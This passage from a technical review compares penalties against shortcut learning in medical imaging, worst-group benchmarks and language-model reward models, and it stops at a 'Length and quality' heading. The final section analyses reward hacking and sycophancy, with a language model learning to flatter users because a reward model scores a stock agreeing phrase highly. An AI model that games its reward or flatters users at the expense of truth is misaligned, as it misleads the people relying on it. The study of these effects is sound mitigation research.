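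Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) had earlier found much the same order in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, which did not include MMD. They used a larger network on the same X-ray task and measured 45.8 for ordinary training, 79.8 for rebalancing, 87.7 for mutual information, 67.4 for an adversary and 53.4 for distance correlation. They did not combine rebalancing with any of the penalties, so distance correlation appeared to fail. In the newer benchmark, rebalancing the data first raised its score from 49 to 85.

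The argument about base rates offers an explanation. Suppose the blocks are perfectly separated, so the task block records only whether there is an effusion and the attribute block records only the patient's sex. These match in 95% of the training data, so the blocks' distance correlation is still 0.9. If both blocks recorded both facts, it would be 1. The penalty is therefore almost the same for the best outcome as for the worst, and pushing it towards zero would force the network to lose accuracy on the disease, sex or both. After rebalancing, perfectly separated blocks have a distance correlation of zero. An adversary has the same problem with unbalanced data, because it could predict sex correctly 95% of the time from a block that perfectly recorded only the disease. On the X-rays, the adversary without rebalancing got worse once the correlation exceeded 90%, while the version with rebalancing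 stayed stable up to 98%.

Mutual information should have the same problem, yet it did well without rebalancing. In the unbalanced data, perfectly separated blocks share 0.49 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), whereas blocks that both record both facts share 0.89. One possible explanation is that this difference is large enough that a moderate penalty could remove most of it and leave the part that comes from the correlation itself. However, the method performed worse than ordinary training on data like the training set, with an AUROC of 93.8 against 98.5 in the 2024 study.

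The benefit of any remedy also depended on how strong the correlation was. Müller and Berens varied this in the training data and found no substantial gain on the digits at correlations up to 85%. On the retinal scans, improvements appeared at around 90%, and at 98% the best methods gained 40 to 50 points. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

### How much of the attribute remains

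A high AUROC on the inverted set shows that the final layer does not rely much on the attribute, but the attribute may still be present in the task block. Müller and Berens tested this by predicting each image's attribute from the 30 images with the most similar task blocks. On the balanced test data, chance is 50%. For the adversary, which has no blocks, they used the whole representation. The table again gives results without and with rebalancing:

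| Accuracy on the attribute (%) | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 80 / 84 | 85 / 67 | 84 / 80 |
| Adversary | 59 / 55 | 69 / 61 | 76 / 65 |
| Distance correlation | 64 / 52 | 76 / 54 | 77 / 55 |
| Mutual information | 48 / 52 | 52 / 50 | 53 / 54 |
| MMD between the blocks | 72 / 98 | 82 / 60 | 88 / 96 |

Rebalancing alone gave an AUROC of 97 on the inverted digits, but stroke thickness could still be predicted from the task block 84% of the time. That remaining information matters mainly if someone reuses the representation, and the penalties helped remove it, which the AUROC did not show. Distance correlation with rebalancing lowered the accuracy of such predictions to between 52% and 55% on all three collections, close to chance.

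MMD with rebalancing had the opposite effect on two of the three, making stroke thickness and the artificial filter almost perfectly predictable from a block that was supposed to exclude them.

On the digits, ordinary training converged in 1 minute, while training with mutual information took 501 minutes, or 103 with rebalancing. On the X-rays, these times were 6, 52 and 23 minutes. With rebalancing, distance correlation converged in 3 minutes on both collections and MMD in 1. Distance correlation therefore gave most of the benefit of mutual information in a small fraction of the training time, at least for blocks of two numbers; Müller and Berens did not test longer representations. They also found that the task block often collapsed onto a line under distance correlation with rebalancing, which does no harm in a yes-or-no task but might in one with many classes.

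### What the MMD term compares

Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed, and call for further study. Their published formula points to a simpler explanation. For a batch of N images, it is

average k(task block i, task block j) + average k(attribute block i, attribute block j) − 2 · average k(task block i, attribute block j)

where the first two averages leave out pairs of an image with itself. This is the MMD² between the distribution of task blocks and the distribution of attribute blocks. It treats the blocks as two samples of points and measures whether the points lie in the same places. The patient's sex does not appear in it, and neither does the fact that a particular task block and a particular attribute block belong to the same image, except through a small contribution from the N pairs with i = j in the last average.

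Matching two distributions is different from making two variables independent. First-born and second-born twins have practically the same distribution of heights, but one twin's height predicts the other's very well. Conversely, a person's height in centimetres and the last digit of their phone number are independent but have different distributions.

A network can therefore satisfy this penalty completely by putting the same vector in both blocks. If that vector records both the disease and the attribute, both prediction losses can be low as well. The formula even favours copies slightly. If the two blocks are independent but have the same distribution, the estimate averages zero. If they are exact copies, it equals

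−2(1 − s) / N

where s is the average similarity of two different images, for a kernel that gives identical points a similarity of 1. With s = 0.6 and the batches of 50 that Müller and Berens used for X-rays, that is −0.016.

The retinal scans fit this account. With the MMD term and rebalancing, both blocks predicted the artificial filter 96% of the time. The attribute block also predicted drusen 80% of the time, compared with 54% under rebalancing alone, so information had leaked in both directions. The X-rays fit less well, because the MMD term with rebalancing reduced the accuracy of predicting sex from 67% to 60%. The low AUROC may have another cause, such as training for only one pass through the data.

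In either case, the benchmark does not show how well a penalty that compares groups of patients would have worked. Müller and Berens cite the Variational Fair Autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues as a precedent for their MMD term, but that model compared representations of examples with different attribute values.

### MMD as a test of independence

MMD can test for independence if it compares the right two distributions. Take the pair (U, V), where U is the task block and V the attribute block of the same image. Then pair each U with the V of another image chosen at random. If the blocks are independent, the mismatched pairs have the same distribution as the true ones, and otherwise they do not. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the MMD between these two distributions, which statisticians call the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur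 and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, define it with a kernel that multiplies a similarity k for the first part of the pair by a similarity l for the second. Its square is

HSIC² = E[ k(u, u′) l(v, v′) ] + E[ k(u, u′) ] · E[ l(v, v′) ] − 2 E[ k(u, u′) l(v, v″) ]

where (u, v), (u′, v′) and (u″, v″) come from three different images. The value is positive if images with similar task blocks also tend to have similar attribute blocks. With Gaussian kernels, it is zero only when the blocks are independent.

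A small example separates matching from independence. Let the task block be a single number, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and use Gaussian kernels with σ = 1:

| Attribute block | MMD² between the blocks | HSIC² |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the task block | 0 | 0.039 |
| 0 or 1, equal to the task block 95% of the time | 0 | 0.031 |
| 0 or 1, independent of the task block | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 3, independent of the task block | 1.16 | 0 |

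The MMD between the blocks is zero in the three cases where their distributions coincide, however dependent the blocks are, and large in a case where the blocks are independent. HSIC orders the cases as a separation penalty should. The second row resembles the benchmark's training data. Müller and Berens balanced both the label and the attribute, so a block recording only the disease and one recording only the patient's sex could already have the same distribution.

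HSIC is fairly easy to use in training. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, added its square to the loss of an image encoder to make the length of each embedding independent of its direction. The term reduced the measured dependence from 114.7 to 18.7 (in units of its standard deviation when lengths are shuffled among images). It also reduced accuracy slightly, from 81.0% to 80.0%, and Das and Chaudhari argue that length and direction ought to be related in such an encoder. The penalty can therefore reduce dependence substantially, but removing the wrong dependence can lower accuracy.

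Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that distance covariance is a case of HSIC, with kernels built from distances instead of Gaussian ones. The squared distance covariance is exactly four times HSIC². Distance correlation is a normalised distance covariance, so the benchmark did include a normalised MMD between true and mismatched pairs, and after rebalancing it was among the best methods. The benchmark's poor result for "MMD" is therefore weak evidence against kernel methods in general.

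### What this means for a penalty on groups

A penalty that compares groups does test independence, in this case between the whole representation and the attribute. If the representations of men and women have the same distribution, knowing the patient's sex says nothing about the representation, and the reverse is also true. Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing*, show that the two calculations agree up to a constant. For a two-valued attribute,

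HSIC² between representation and attribute = 2p²(1 − p)²(1 − s) · MMD² between the groups

where p is one group's share of the data and s the similarity that the kernel assigns to the two attribute values. The constant matters when setting λ. In Waterbirds, where 26% of the training images have water backgrounds, it is about 0.6 times as large as it would be for equal groups, so the same λ gives a weaker penalty. With more than two groups and equal similarity between all of them, HSIC² compares each group with the whole dataset and weights the comparison by the square of the group's share. A hospital that supplies 2% of the scans then counts a hundredth as much as one that supplies 20%. The criterion also works when the attribute is a continuous quantity, such as the length of a response, and there are no groups to compare.

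Another distance between groups, CORAL (correlation alignment), penalises the squared differences between the entries of the two groups' covariance matrices. It takes little compute and has no bandwidth to set, but by itself it misses a difference in means. For example, the groups {0, 1} and {1, 2} have different means but the same variance, so their CORAL penalty is zero. Matching both means and covariances is equivalent to using MMD with a polynomial kernel of degree two.

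Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one group must move to turn it into the other. For example, the distance between {0, 1} and {1, 2} is 1. Sejdinovic and colleagues place it in the same family as MMD because both measure the largest difference in averages over a class of functions. For Wasserstein distance, these are the functions whose slope never exceeds 1. Points far apart still contribute a useful gradient, whereas a Gaussian kernel with a narrow bandwidth gives them practically none. In one dimension, the calculation only requires sorting, and Das and Chaudhari use this version to match the lengths of embeddings to a target distribution. In many dimensions, it requires finding the best assignment of points in one group to points in the other, which takes much more computation than MMD's sum over pairs.

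Kavak and colleagues provide a comparison that does include a conditional MMD penalty between groups, though not on medical images. They trained on biased data and tested on unbiased data. In FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces, the label was the sex that annotators had assigned, and the attribute was light or dark skin tone:

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
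| No remedy | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Conditional MMD between groups | 85.3 | 82.4 |
| Adversary | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Conditional form of HSIC | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Conditional distance correlation | 87.4 | 85.0 |
| No bias in the training data | 90.8 | 90.4 |

MMD did respectably here, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the shortcut on Waterbirds and half of it on FairFace. The ranking of the methods changed with the data. Conditional HSIC hardly helped on FairFace, but on MNLI it reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.6%, well above conditional MMD. The adversary fell to 35.6% on MNLI, far below a model with no remedy. Kavak and colleagues were testing their own version of distance correlation, but they gave most of its competitors a wider search over settings.

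Panda and colleagues also show that when an attribute has two values, as these do, distance covariance is a distance between the two groups. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that this distance is a form of MMD. Within each label, the two penalties therefore differ only in their kernel and normalisation. The normalisation may explain part of the gap on MNLI, because it prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking its outputs.

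The usual way of calculating conditional distance correlation takes a lot of memory, because it requires a table of n³ numbers for a batch of n examples, or a billion for a batch of 1,000. Kavak and colleagues rearranged the sums to get the same result from tables of n² numbers, or a million each for the same batch. Calculating MMD between groups also requires tables no larger than n² numbers.

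## Worst-group benchmarks: the penalty against simpler remedies

A developer who has recorded the spurious attribute can use it in simpler ways than penalising differences between groups' representations. Researchers have compared these options on Waterbirds and similar datasets, mostly by worst-group accuracy.

### Three simpler remedies

Reweighting can be used without any penalty. In most benchmarks, each example's weight is inversely proportional to the number of training examples with the same label and attribute. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land counts 3,498/56 ≈ 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Resampling instead draws the rare examples more often.

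Sagawa and colleagues introduced a second remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), in the same paper as Waterbirds. It trains the network on its worst combination:

minimise over networks: the maximum over q of Σ q_g · (average loss on combination g)

The weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1, so the weighted loss is largest when all the weight is on the combination with the highest loss. In practice, training shifts the weights gradually, multiplying each q_g by exp(η · loss on g) at every step and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.01, if one combination's loss stays one unit above another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps and 148 in 500. Unlike weights based on counts, these depend on the network's current losses, so they become less useful once a large network has fitted every training image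 and all the losses are close to zero. GroupDRO therefore depends heavily on stopping the training early or regularising it strongly.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a third remedy in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They train a network normally, then keep its embedding and fit a new final layer on a small set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. This method, called deep feature reweighting, assumes that ordinary training already learns the bird's features well enough and that only the final layer gives the background too much weight. If so, the embedding can still encode the background as long as the final layer ignores it.

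### Penalising what the classifier uses

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines GroupDRO with a penalty that involves both the embedding and the final layer. The method, SCER, first computes the mean embedding of each combination of bird type and background. The spurious direction, Δ_spur, is the difference between the land and water means for each bird type, averaged over bird types. The core direction, Δ_core, is the difference between the waterbird and landbird means for each background, averaged over backgrounds.

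Let β be the final layer's weight vector, so that the classifier's score is β · φ(X), and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings. SCER uses two quantities:

s = β · Δ_spur / √(βᵀΣβ) and c = β · Δ_core / √(βᵀΣβ)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the score. So s is the number of standard deviations by which the score moves, on average, when the background changes and the type of bird does not, and c is the movement when the bird changes and the background does not. The training objective is

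total loss = GroupDRO loss + λ_spur · s − λ_core · c

A conditional MMD penalty compares whole distributions of embeddings, whereas SCER compares only their means along β, the direction that the final layer uses. SCER therefore does not penalise differences in spread between backgrounds, or even a large difference in means if it lies at right angles to β. SCER also changes the final layer directly, unlike an MMD penalty on the embedding.

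Dividing by the standard deviation stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its embeddings, as it can with MMD at a fixed bandwidth. On coloured digits where colour matched the label 95% of the time, Park and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% with this scaling, 70.0% with ordinary Euclidean length, and 70.7% with no penalty.

### A formula for worst-group error

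The theorem behind SCER expresses worst-group error in terms of s and c. It assumes that the embeddings of each combination follow a normal distribution, that all the distributions have the same covariance matrix Σ, and that changing the background shifts the mean by the same amount for both types of bird. Labels and backgrounds are each evenly split, and the rare combinations are practically absent from the training data. Then

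worst-group error = Φ( ½|s| − ½c )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. (Park and colleagues write ± instead of the absolute value.)

Training puts the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two common combinations. For a waterbird on water, bird and background both move the score in the right direction, so the average score is ½(c + s) standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold. For a waterbird on land, the background moves the score in the wrong direction, so the average is only ½(c − s) standard deviations on the correct side.

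Suppose that Σ is the identity matrix, that changing the bird moves the embedding by 2 along one axis, and that changing the background moves it by 3 along another. Ordinary training gives β the direction (2, 3), so c = 1.11 and s = 2.50. The classifier misclassifies 3.6% of the common combinations and 76% of the rare ones. Pointing the final layer along (2, 0) instead makes s zero and the error 16% on every combination. The embedding has not changed, so the MMD between the backgrounds is as large as before. The theorem therefore supports last-layer retraining as much as SCER.

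The theorem also does not quite describe the penalty that Park and colleagues publish. Their formula takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the mean differences, which turns a difference of (1, −1) into (1, 1), a vector at right angles to it. It also averages the alignment over the weight vectors of all the classes. In a standard network with two classes, the prediction loss moves the two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts, so their alignments would largely cancel. Unless the implementation handles the signs differently, the theorem only loosely motivates the penalty, and the case for SCER depends on its experiments.

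### Results against the simpler remedies

Park and colleagues used six datasets. Besides Waterbirds and MNLI, there is CelebA (blond hair, with gender as the attribute), MetaShift (cats or dogs, indoors or outdoors), CivilComments (toxic online comments, with mentions of eight demographic groups) and ColorMNIST (digits coloured red or green). The table gives worst-group accuracy, with 80% agreement between colour and label in ColorMNIST:

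| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNLI | CivilComments | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 30.9 |
| MMD penalty | 83.9 | 24.4 | 85.9 | 69.1 | 54.5 | 27.5 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 76.0 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 85.6 | 68.8 | 72.5 | 73.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 | 90.4 | 85.4 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 67.3 |
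| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 73.6 |

SCER has the highest figure in every column, but it leads the next best method shown by at most 1.5 points. On Waterbirds and ColorMNIST the lead is 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. A quarter of the labels in ColorMNIST are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that ignores colour can't be expected to score above 75%, and several methods come close to that limit. SCER's main advantage is consistency, since each simpler remedy does badly on at least one dataset. Reweighting, for example, is 8 points behind on MNLI.

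Part of the gap comes from tuning. Park and colleagues also compared SCER with published results for GroupDRO with early stopping, using the same set-up as the paper that reported them. In that comparison, GroupDRO reached 90.7% on Waterbirds, and the gap shrank from 12.6 points to 1.0. The gaps on CelebA and MNLI were 1.3 and 4.4 points. Because SCER includes GroupDRO, these gaps are the fairest available estimate of what the penalty adds.

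The penalty helped more when exceptions to the shortcut were scarce. With 99% agreement between colour and label, SCER's worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for GroupDRO and 45.4% for resampling. When one of the four combinations of colour and label was missing from the training data, SCER reached 59.6%, GroupDRO 44.1% and reweighting 10.0%. No weight can compensate for a combination with no examples, but SCER can still measure the effect of colour using the other label and penalise the classifier for relying on it. This works only if colour shifts the embeddings of both labels in roughly the same way, as the theorem assumes.

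SCER took 0.099 seconds per training step, compared with 0.065 for ordinary training and 0.092 for GroupDRO, so the penalty adds about 8% to GroupDRO's time per step. Park and colleagues report 0.103 seconds for last-layer retraining, but a developer who already has a trained network only has to fit the final layer. Last-layer retraining also needs attribute labels only for the small balanced set, while SCER needs them for all the training data.

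### Leaving the attribute in the representation

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested the idea behind last-layer retraining more directly. They split each network into its embedding and its final layer, and trained each part with or without balanced data. On datasets where the problem was mainly spurious correlation, using balanced data for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ordinary training, while using it only for the embedding lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The ordinary embedding evidently contained the features that the classifier needed. The test shows that balanced sampling does little for the embedding, but it did not include an invariance penalty, which might do more.

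However, they found that balancing the final layer made no difference when the main problem was that some attribute values were rare, while balancing the embedding's training gained 1.1 points. Neither helped when the test data contained attributes that were absent from training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

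The formula for worst-group error suggests one reason. A final layer fitted on a small balanced set will not be exactly at right angles to the spurious direction, and removing more of the spurious attribute from the embedding reduces the error that a small tilt adds. In the example where changing the bird moves the embedding by 2, suppose the new final layer is tilted by about 6 degrees towards the background. The worst-group error then rises from 16% to 20% if changing the background moves the embedding by 3, and to 31% if it moves the embedding by 10.

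Removing the attribute also matters if someone will reuse the embedding for another task. Last-layer retraining can't recover a feature that ordinary training never learned. Park and colleagues argue that ordinary training can fail to learn a feature when a rare combination is missing altogether, though they did not include last-layer retraining in that test.

It is less clear how much of the attribute SCER removes. In two-dimensional plots of Waterbirds embeddings, ordinary training produced clusters that followed the background, GroupDRO still separated the backgrounds within each type of bird, and SCER mixed the backgrounds together. However, such plots distort distances, and the background may still be easy to predict from the full embedding. SCER's penalty does not push training to remove differences that the final layer does not use. Training a new classifier to predict the background,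 as Louizos and colleagues did for lighting, would have been a stronger test.

### MMD and CORAL in earlier benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made the first large comparison, though on a related problem. It introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods, including MMD and CORAL penalties between the training domains, by training on all the domains but one and testing on the one left out. After training 45,900 networks, they concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on every dataset. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7%, above the best published result of 84.5%. Some of that lead came from a larger network, but the nine methods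 in DomainBed all used the same networks, and matching distributions gave no clear advantage there.

This is only weak evidence against a penalty on shortcuts. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain probably carries no information about how images relate to labels. If using the domain barely helps a network predict labels, encoding it in the representation does little harm. Matching representations across the training domains also doesn't guarantee that those from a new domain will match them.

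Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's other main argument is that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because differences in tuning can look like differences between methods. They compared three ways to choose among the networks produced by tuning a penalty's weight. The first uses held-out images from the training domains, which assumes that the test data will be similar. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and keeps the settings that work best on the domains left out. The third uses images from the test domain itself, which they allow only if the result is openly declared an oracle.

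Yang and colleagues later compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. With the attribute known throughout and the settings chosen by an oracle, their published averages are 59.7 for MMD, 62.0 for ordinary training and 70.8 for reweighting. These averages include three datasets scored by measures other than worst-group accuracy. On the other nine, the averages are 61.9, 64.7 and 74.9, so the methods' ranking is the same.

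MMD ranks below ordinary training only because of CelebA. Without that dataset, MMD averages 66.6 and ordinary training 65.0, though reweighting is still well ahead at 73.0. On CelebA, the MMD network classified 92.5% of all faces correctly but only 24.4% of those in the worst combination, and it missed about half of the people with blond hair. This is probably because blond hair is much more common among the women in CelebA than among the men. Yang and colleagues describe a penalty that matches feature distributions, and they don't mention the label or weights. A network can easily satisfy such a penalty by predicting blond hair less often for women.

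The CheXpert figures are also odd, because MMD and ordinary training have identical results, including standard deviations, on all ten measures. Either the penalty had no effect or the table repeats a row, so the comparison cannot show whether matching helps.

The simpler remedies also have a drawback that worst-group accuracy does not measure. On CheXpert, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 50.2% to 75.7%, but precision (the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct) fell from 37.6% to 28.2% on the worse class. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off across methods and warn against using worst-group accuracy as the only measure, especially in medicine.

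### Choosing a model without group labels

All these rankings depend on what the developer knows. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the attribute recorded only for the validation data, and then not at all. Methods that normally balance combinations of label and attribute could then balance only the labels during training. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA changed as follows:

| Method | Attribute known throughout | Known only for validation | Unknown |
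|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| GroupDRO | 89.0 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| Reweighting | 89.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| Resampling | 87.4 | 82.2 | 74.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.4 | 86.3 | 73.7 |

Resampling rises from last of the four remedies to first, and each of the four loses 8 to 13 points from the second column to the third. Averaged over all twelve datasets, reweighting did best when the attribute was known, and last-layer retraining did best when it was not. The MMD and CORAL penalties are missing from the comparison in both harder settings because they need the attribute during training.

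Without group labels, the obvious rule is to keep the model with the highest overall accuracy on validation data. Over the twelve datasets, this rule gave worst-group accuracy an average of 10.2 points lower than an oracle that chose by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The gap was 31 points on CheXpert, where only about a tenth of the X-rays show no illness, so a model can do badly on them with little effect on its overall accuracy. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels, reduced the gap to 0.4 points on CheXpert and an average of 2.4 points overall. This rule works less well when the group the model does badly on is a small part of its class, like blond men in CelebA, where the gap was 5.0 points.

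Another option is to infer the groups from the training data. Park and colleagues did this by combining SCER with an existing inference method. On coloured digits, when the inferred groups matched the true ones more than 95% of the time, SCER reached an average accuracy of 72.6% and GroupDRO, using the same inferred groups, reached 68.2%. Results varied by several points between runs, so this gap is not conclusive. When only about 70% of the inferred groups matched, SCER reached 65.1% and GroupDRO 54.6%. Colour is unusually easy to infer, so the experiment does not show that this approach would find subtler shortcuts.

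### Comparisons since 2025

The newer evidence on matching distributions is more limited than it looks in the tables, because Park and colleagues took all their MMD results from Yang and colleagues except the one for ColorMNIST. On ColorMNIST, the penalty scored 27.5%, no better than ordinary training, while reweighting reached 73.4%. Colour and label are strongly correlated in that data, so a penalty that ignores the label would be expected to fail.

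Kavak and colleagues trained new models with a conditional MMD penalty, which helped on Waterbirds, but they did not compare it with reweighting or last-layer retraining. Müller and Berens included rebalancing in their comparison, but their MMD term compared two parts of the embedding instead of two groups. None of these comparisons includes the weighted penalty with two-step validation that Makar and colleagues recommend.

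A developer who knows the attribute therefore has good reason to try reweighting, GroupDRO with early stopping or last-layer retraining first. These methods are simple, and on most of these datasets the best of them comes within about a point of SCER. The results favour adding a penalty on the embedding mainly when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare or one combination of label and attribute is missing. A marginal MMD penalty without weights showed no dependable benefit and did serious harm on CelebA.

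## Reward models for language models: sycophancy, length, concepts and demographics

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses as a stand-in for human judgement. Its shortcuts have wider consequences than those of an ordinary classifier, because developers then train the language model to earn higher scores from it. If the reward model gives longer answers extra credit, the language model learns to write at length, whether or not the answers are better. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues added an MMD penalty to reward model training and tested it on four possible shortcuts: a flattering phrase, response length, the topic of a review, and demographic group.

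### From preferences to scores

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each. An annotator has preferred one of them, the chosen response, to the other, the rejected response. The reward model r turns a prompt x and a response y into a single number, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = sigmoid( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

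Training minimises the average of

−log sigmoid( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change them.

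The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to maximise its average score minus β times its divergence from the original model. The optimal model gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Small flaws in the scores therefore have large effects when β is small. Wang and colleagues started from β = 0.01 in their experiment on sycophancy. At that value, a bonus of only 0.05 for a stock phrase would multiply the odds of using it by e⁵, or about 148, if training reached the optimum. Real training stops earlier but shifts the odds in the same direction.

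### How the penalty enters the training

For an attribute with many values, such as length, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into bins and compare every pair of bins:

total loss = average of −log sigmoid( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) + λ · sum over pairs of bins of MMD( scores in one bin, scores in the other )

With 30 bins, there are 435 distinct pairs.

The paper is inconsistent about what the penalty compares. Wang and colleagues define f as the latent representation of a prompt and response, and first write the penalty in terms of f. Their final formula, given above, compares the scores instead. Like any penalty on outputs, a penalty on scores allows the representation to still encode the attribute.

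Matching scores also leaves a loophole specific to preference data. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the preference loss nor which response is best under the reinforcement learning objective. It can change the penalty, though, because the penalty pools scores from different prompts. The reward model can therefore reduce the penalty by shifting all of a prompt's scores up or down, without changing how it ranks the responses.

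Suppose one prompt has a short and a medium response, and another has a medium and a long one. The reward model scores by length alone, giving 0 for short, 1 for medium and 2 for long. With a bandwidth of 1, MMD² summed over the three pairs of length bins is 3.30. Lowering both scores for the second prompt by 1 reduces the total to 1.18, but length still decides every comparison between responses to the same prompt. A network can therefore remove much of the penalty by giving lower scores to all responses to prompts that attract long answers.

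The formula is a marginal penalty, which Wang and colleagues call unconditional. They derive it from a causal diagram in which the response causes the annotator's label and the attribute also biases the label directly. They also test a conditional penalty, which divides the responses into chosen and rejected and compares the bins within each group. The reason is that developers mostly care about whether the model can generate the chosen kind of response. The theorem of Veitch and colleagues gives a more precise criterion, which is to prefer the conditional penalty when the label determines the text.

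An appendix extends the penalty to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. As printed, the penalty compares these ratios rather than their logarithms. This would be hard to use, because the ratio reaches about 14,000 if each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely. The paper reports no experiments with this version.

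### A flattering phrase

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth. To study it, Wang and colleagues added "I think the answer is [correct answer] but I'm really not sure" to an existing set of questions. They then put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response with 80% probability and in front of the rejected response with 20% probability.

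They first fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open language model, to imitate chosen responses. The new dataset had only 1,727 examples, so they mixed in general dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. They then trained reward models with and without a penalty, and used each one to train the language model further. For every test prompt they sampled 50 responses and checked whether all 50 contained the phrase. The table gives averages over three runs of reinforcement learning:

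| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 91 prompts. With so few prompts, chance could move each figure by several points, but it would not explain gaps of 30 and 43 points.

However, requiring all 50 responses to contain the phrase may exaggerate the difference. If every response contained the phrase with the same probability, probabilities of 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% would produce the three figures. Prompts differ in practice, so the actual rate with the conditional penalty could be anywhere between 20% and 98%.

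The table also has no figure for the language model before reinforcement learning. That model had learned from chosen responses, four fifths of which began with the phrase. If it used the phrase 80% of the time, the chance that 50 responses in a row would all use it is about one in 70,000. Without that baseline, the experiment does not show whether the conditional penalty made the model use the phrase less than before or only limited the increase.

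A more basic problem is that the user in these prompts is always right. "Yes, you are right." is then a true statement, and a model that never used it could still accept every false claim a user made. Later work on sycophancy tests for false agreement more directly:

- Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, define sycophancy as shifting towards the user's stance regardless of correctness, and measure how much a model's agreement changes when the wording pushes it one way or the other.
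- *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) compares answers to the same multiple-choice question with and without a user's statement in favour of a wrong option.
- *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts changes of answer only on questions that the model first answered correctly.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) adds the requirement that a model's answers should still respond to evidence, as well as staying the same when someone merely asserts authority. A model that ignored everything the user wrote would resist assertions of authority but fail the added requirement. Counting how often a phrase appears does not measure either behaviour.

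The way Wang and colleagues built the data also favours the conditional penalty. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% are chosen, compared with 20% of those without it. A sound reward model that scores every correct response 1 and every incorrect one 0 gives all chosen responses the same score, with or without the phrase, and likewise all rejected ones, so the conditional penalty is zero. The marginal MMD² is 0.28 at a bandwidth of 1, so the marginal penalty works against this model, as it does against a sound classifier of birds. Since Wang and colleagues placed the phrase according to the label, the result agrees with Veitch and colleagues' theorem. It is weaker evidence about ordinary preference data, where annotators read the responses before they choose.

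A fully enforced marginal penalty would have produced a better figure than an invariant reward model. Suppose the score is 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus b for the phrase. The average is then 0.8 + b with the phrase and 0.2 without it, which are equal only if b = −0.6. A language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the phrase, so a low count on this test cannot distinguish a reward model that gives the phrase no weight from one that lowers the score for it. The observed 62.64% suggests that the penalty was far from zero, even though Wang and colleagues considered values of λ up to 10.

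### Length and quality

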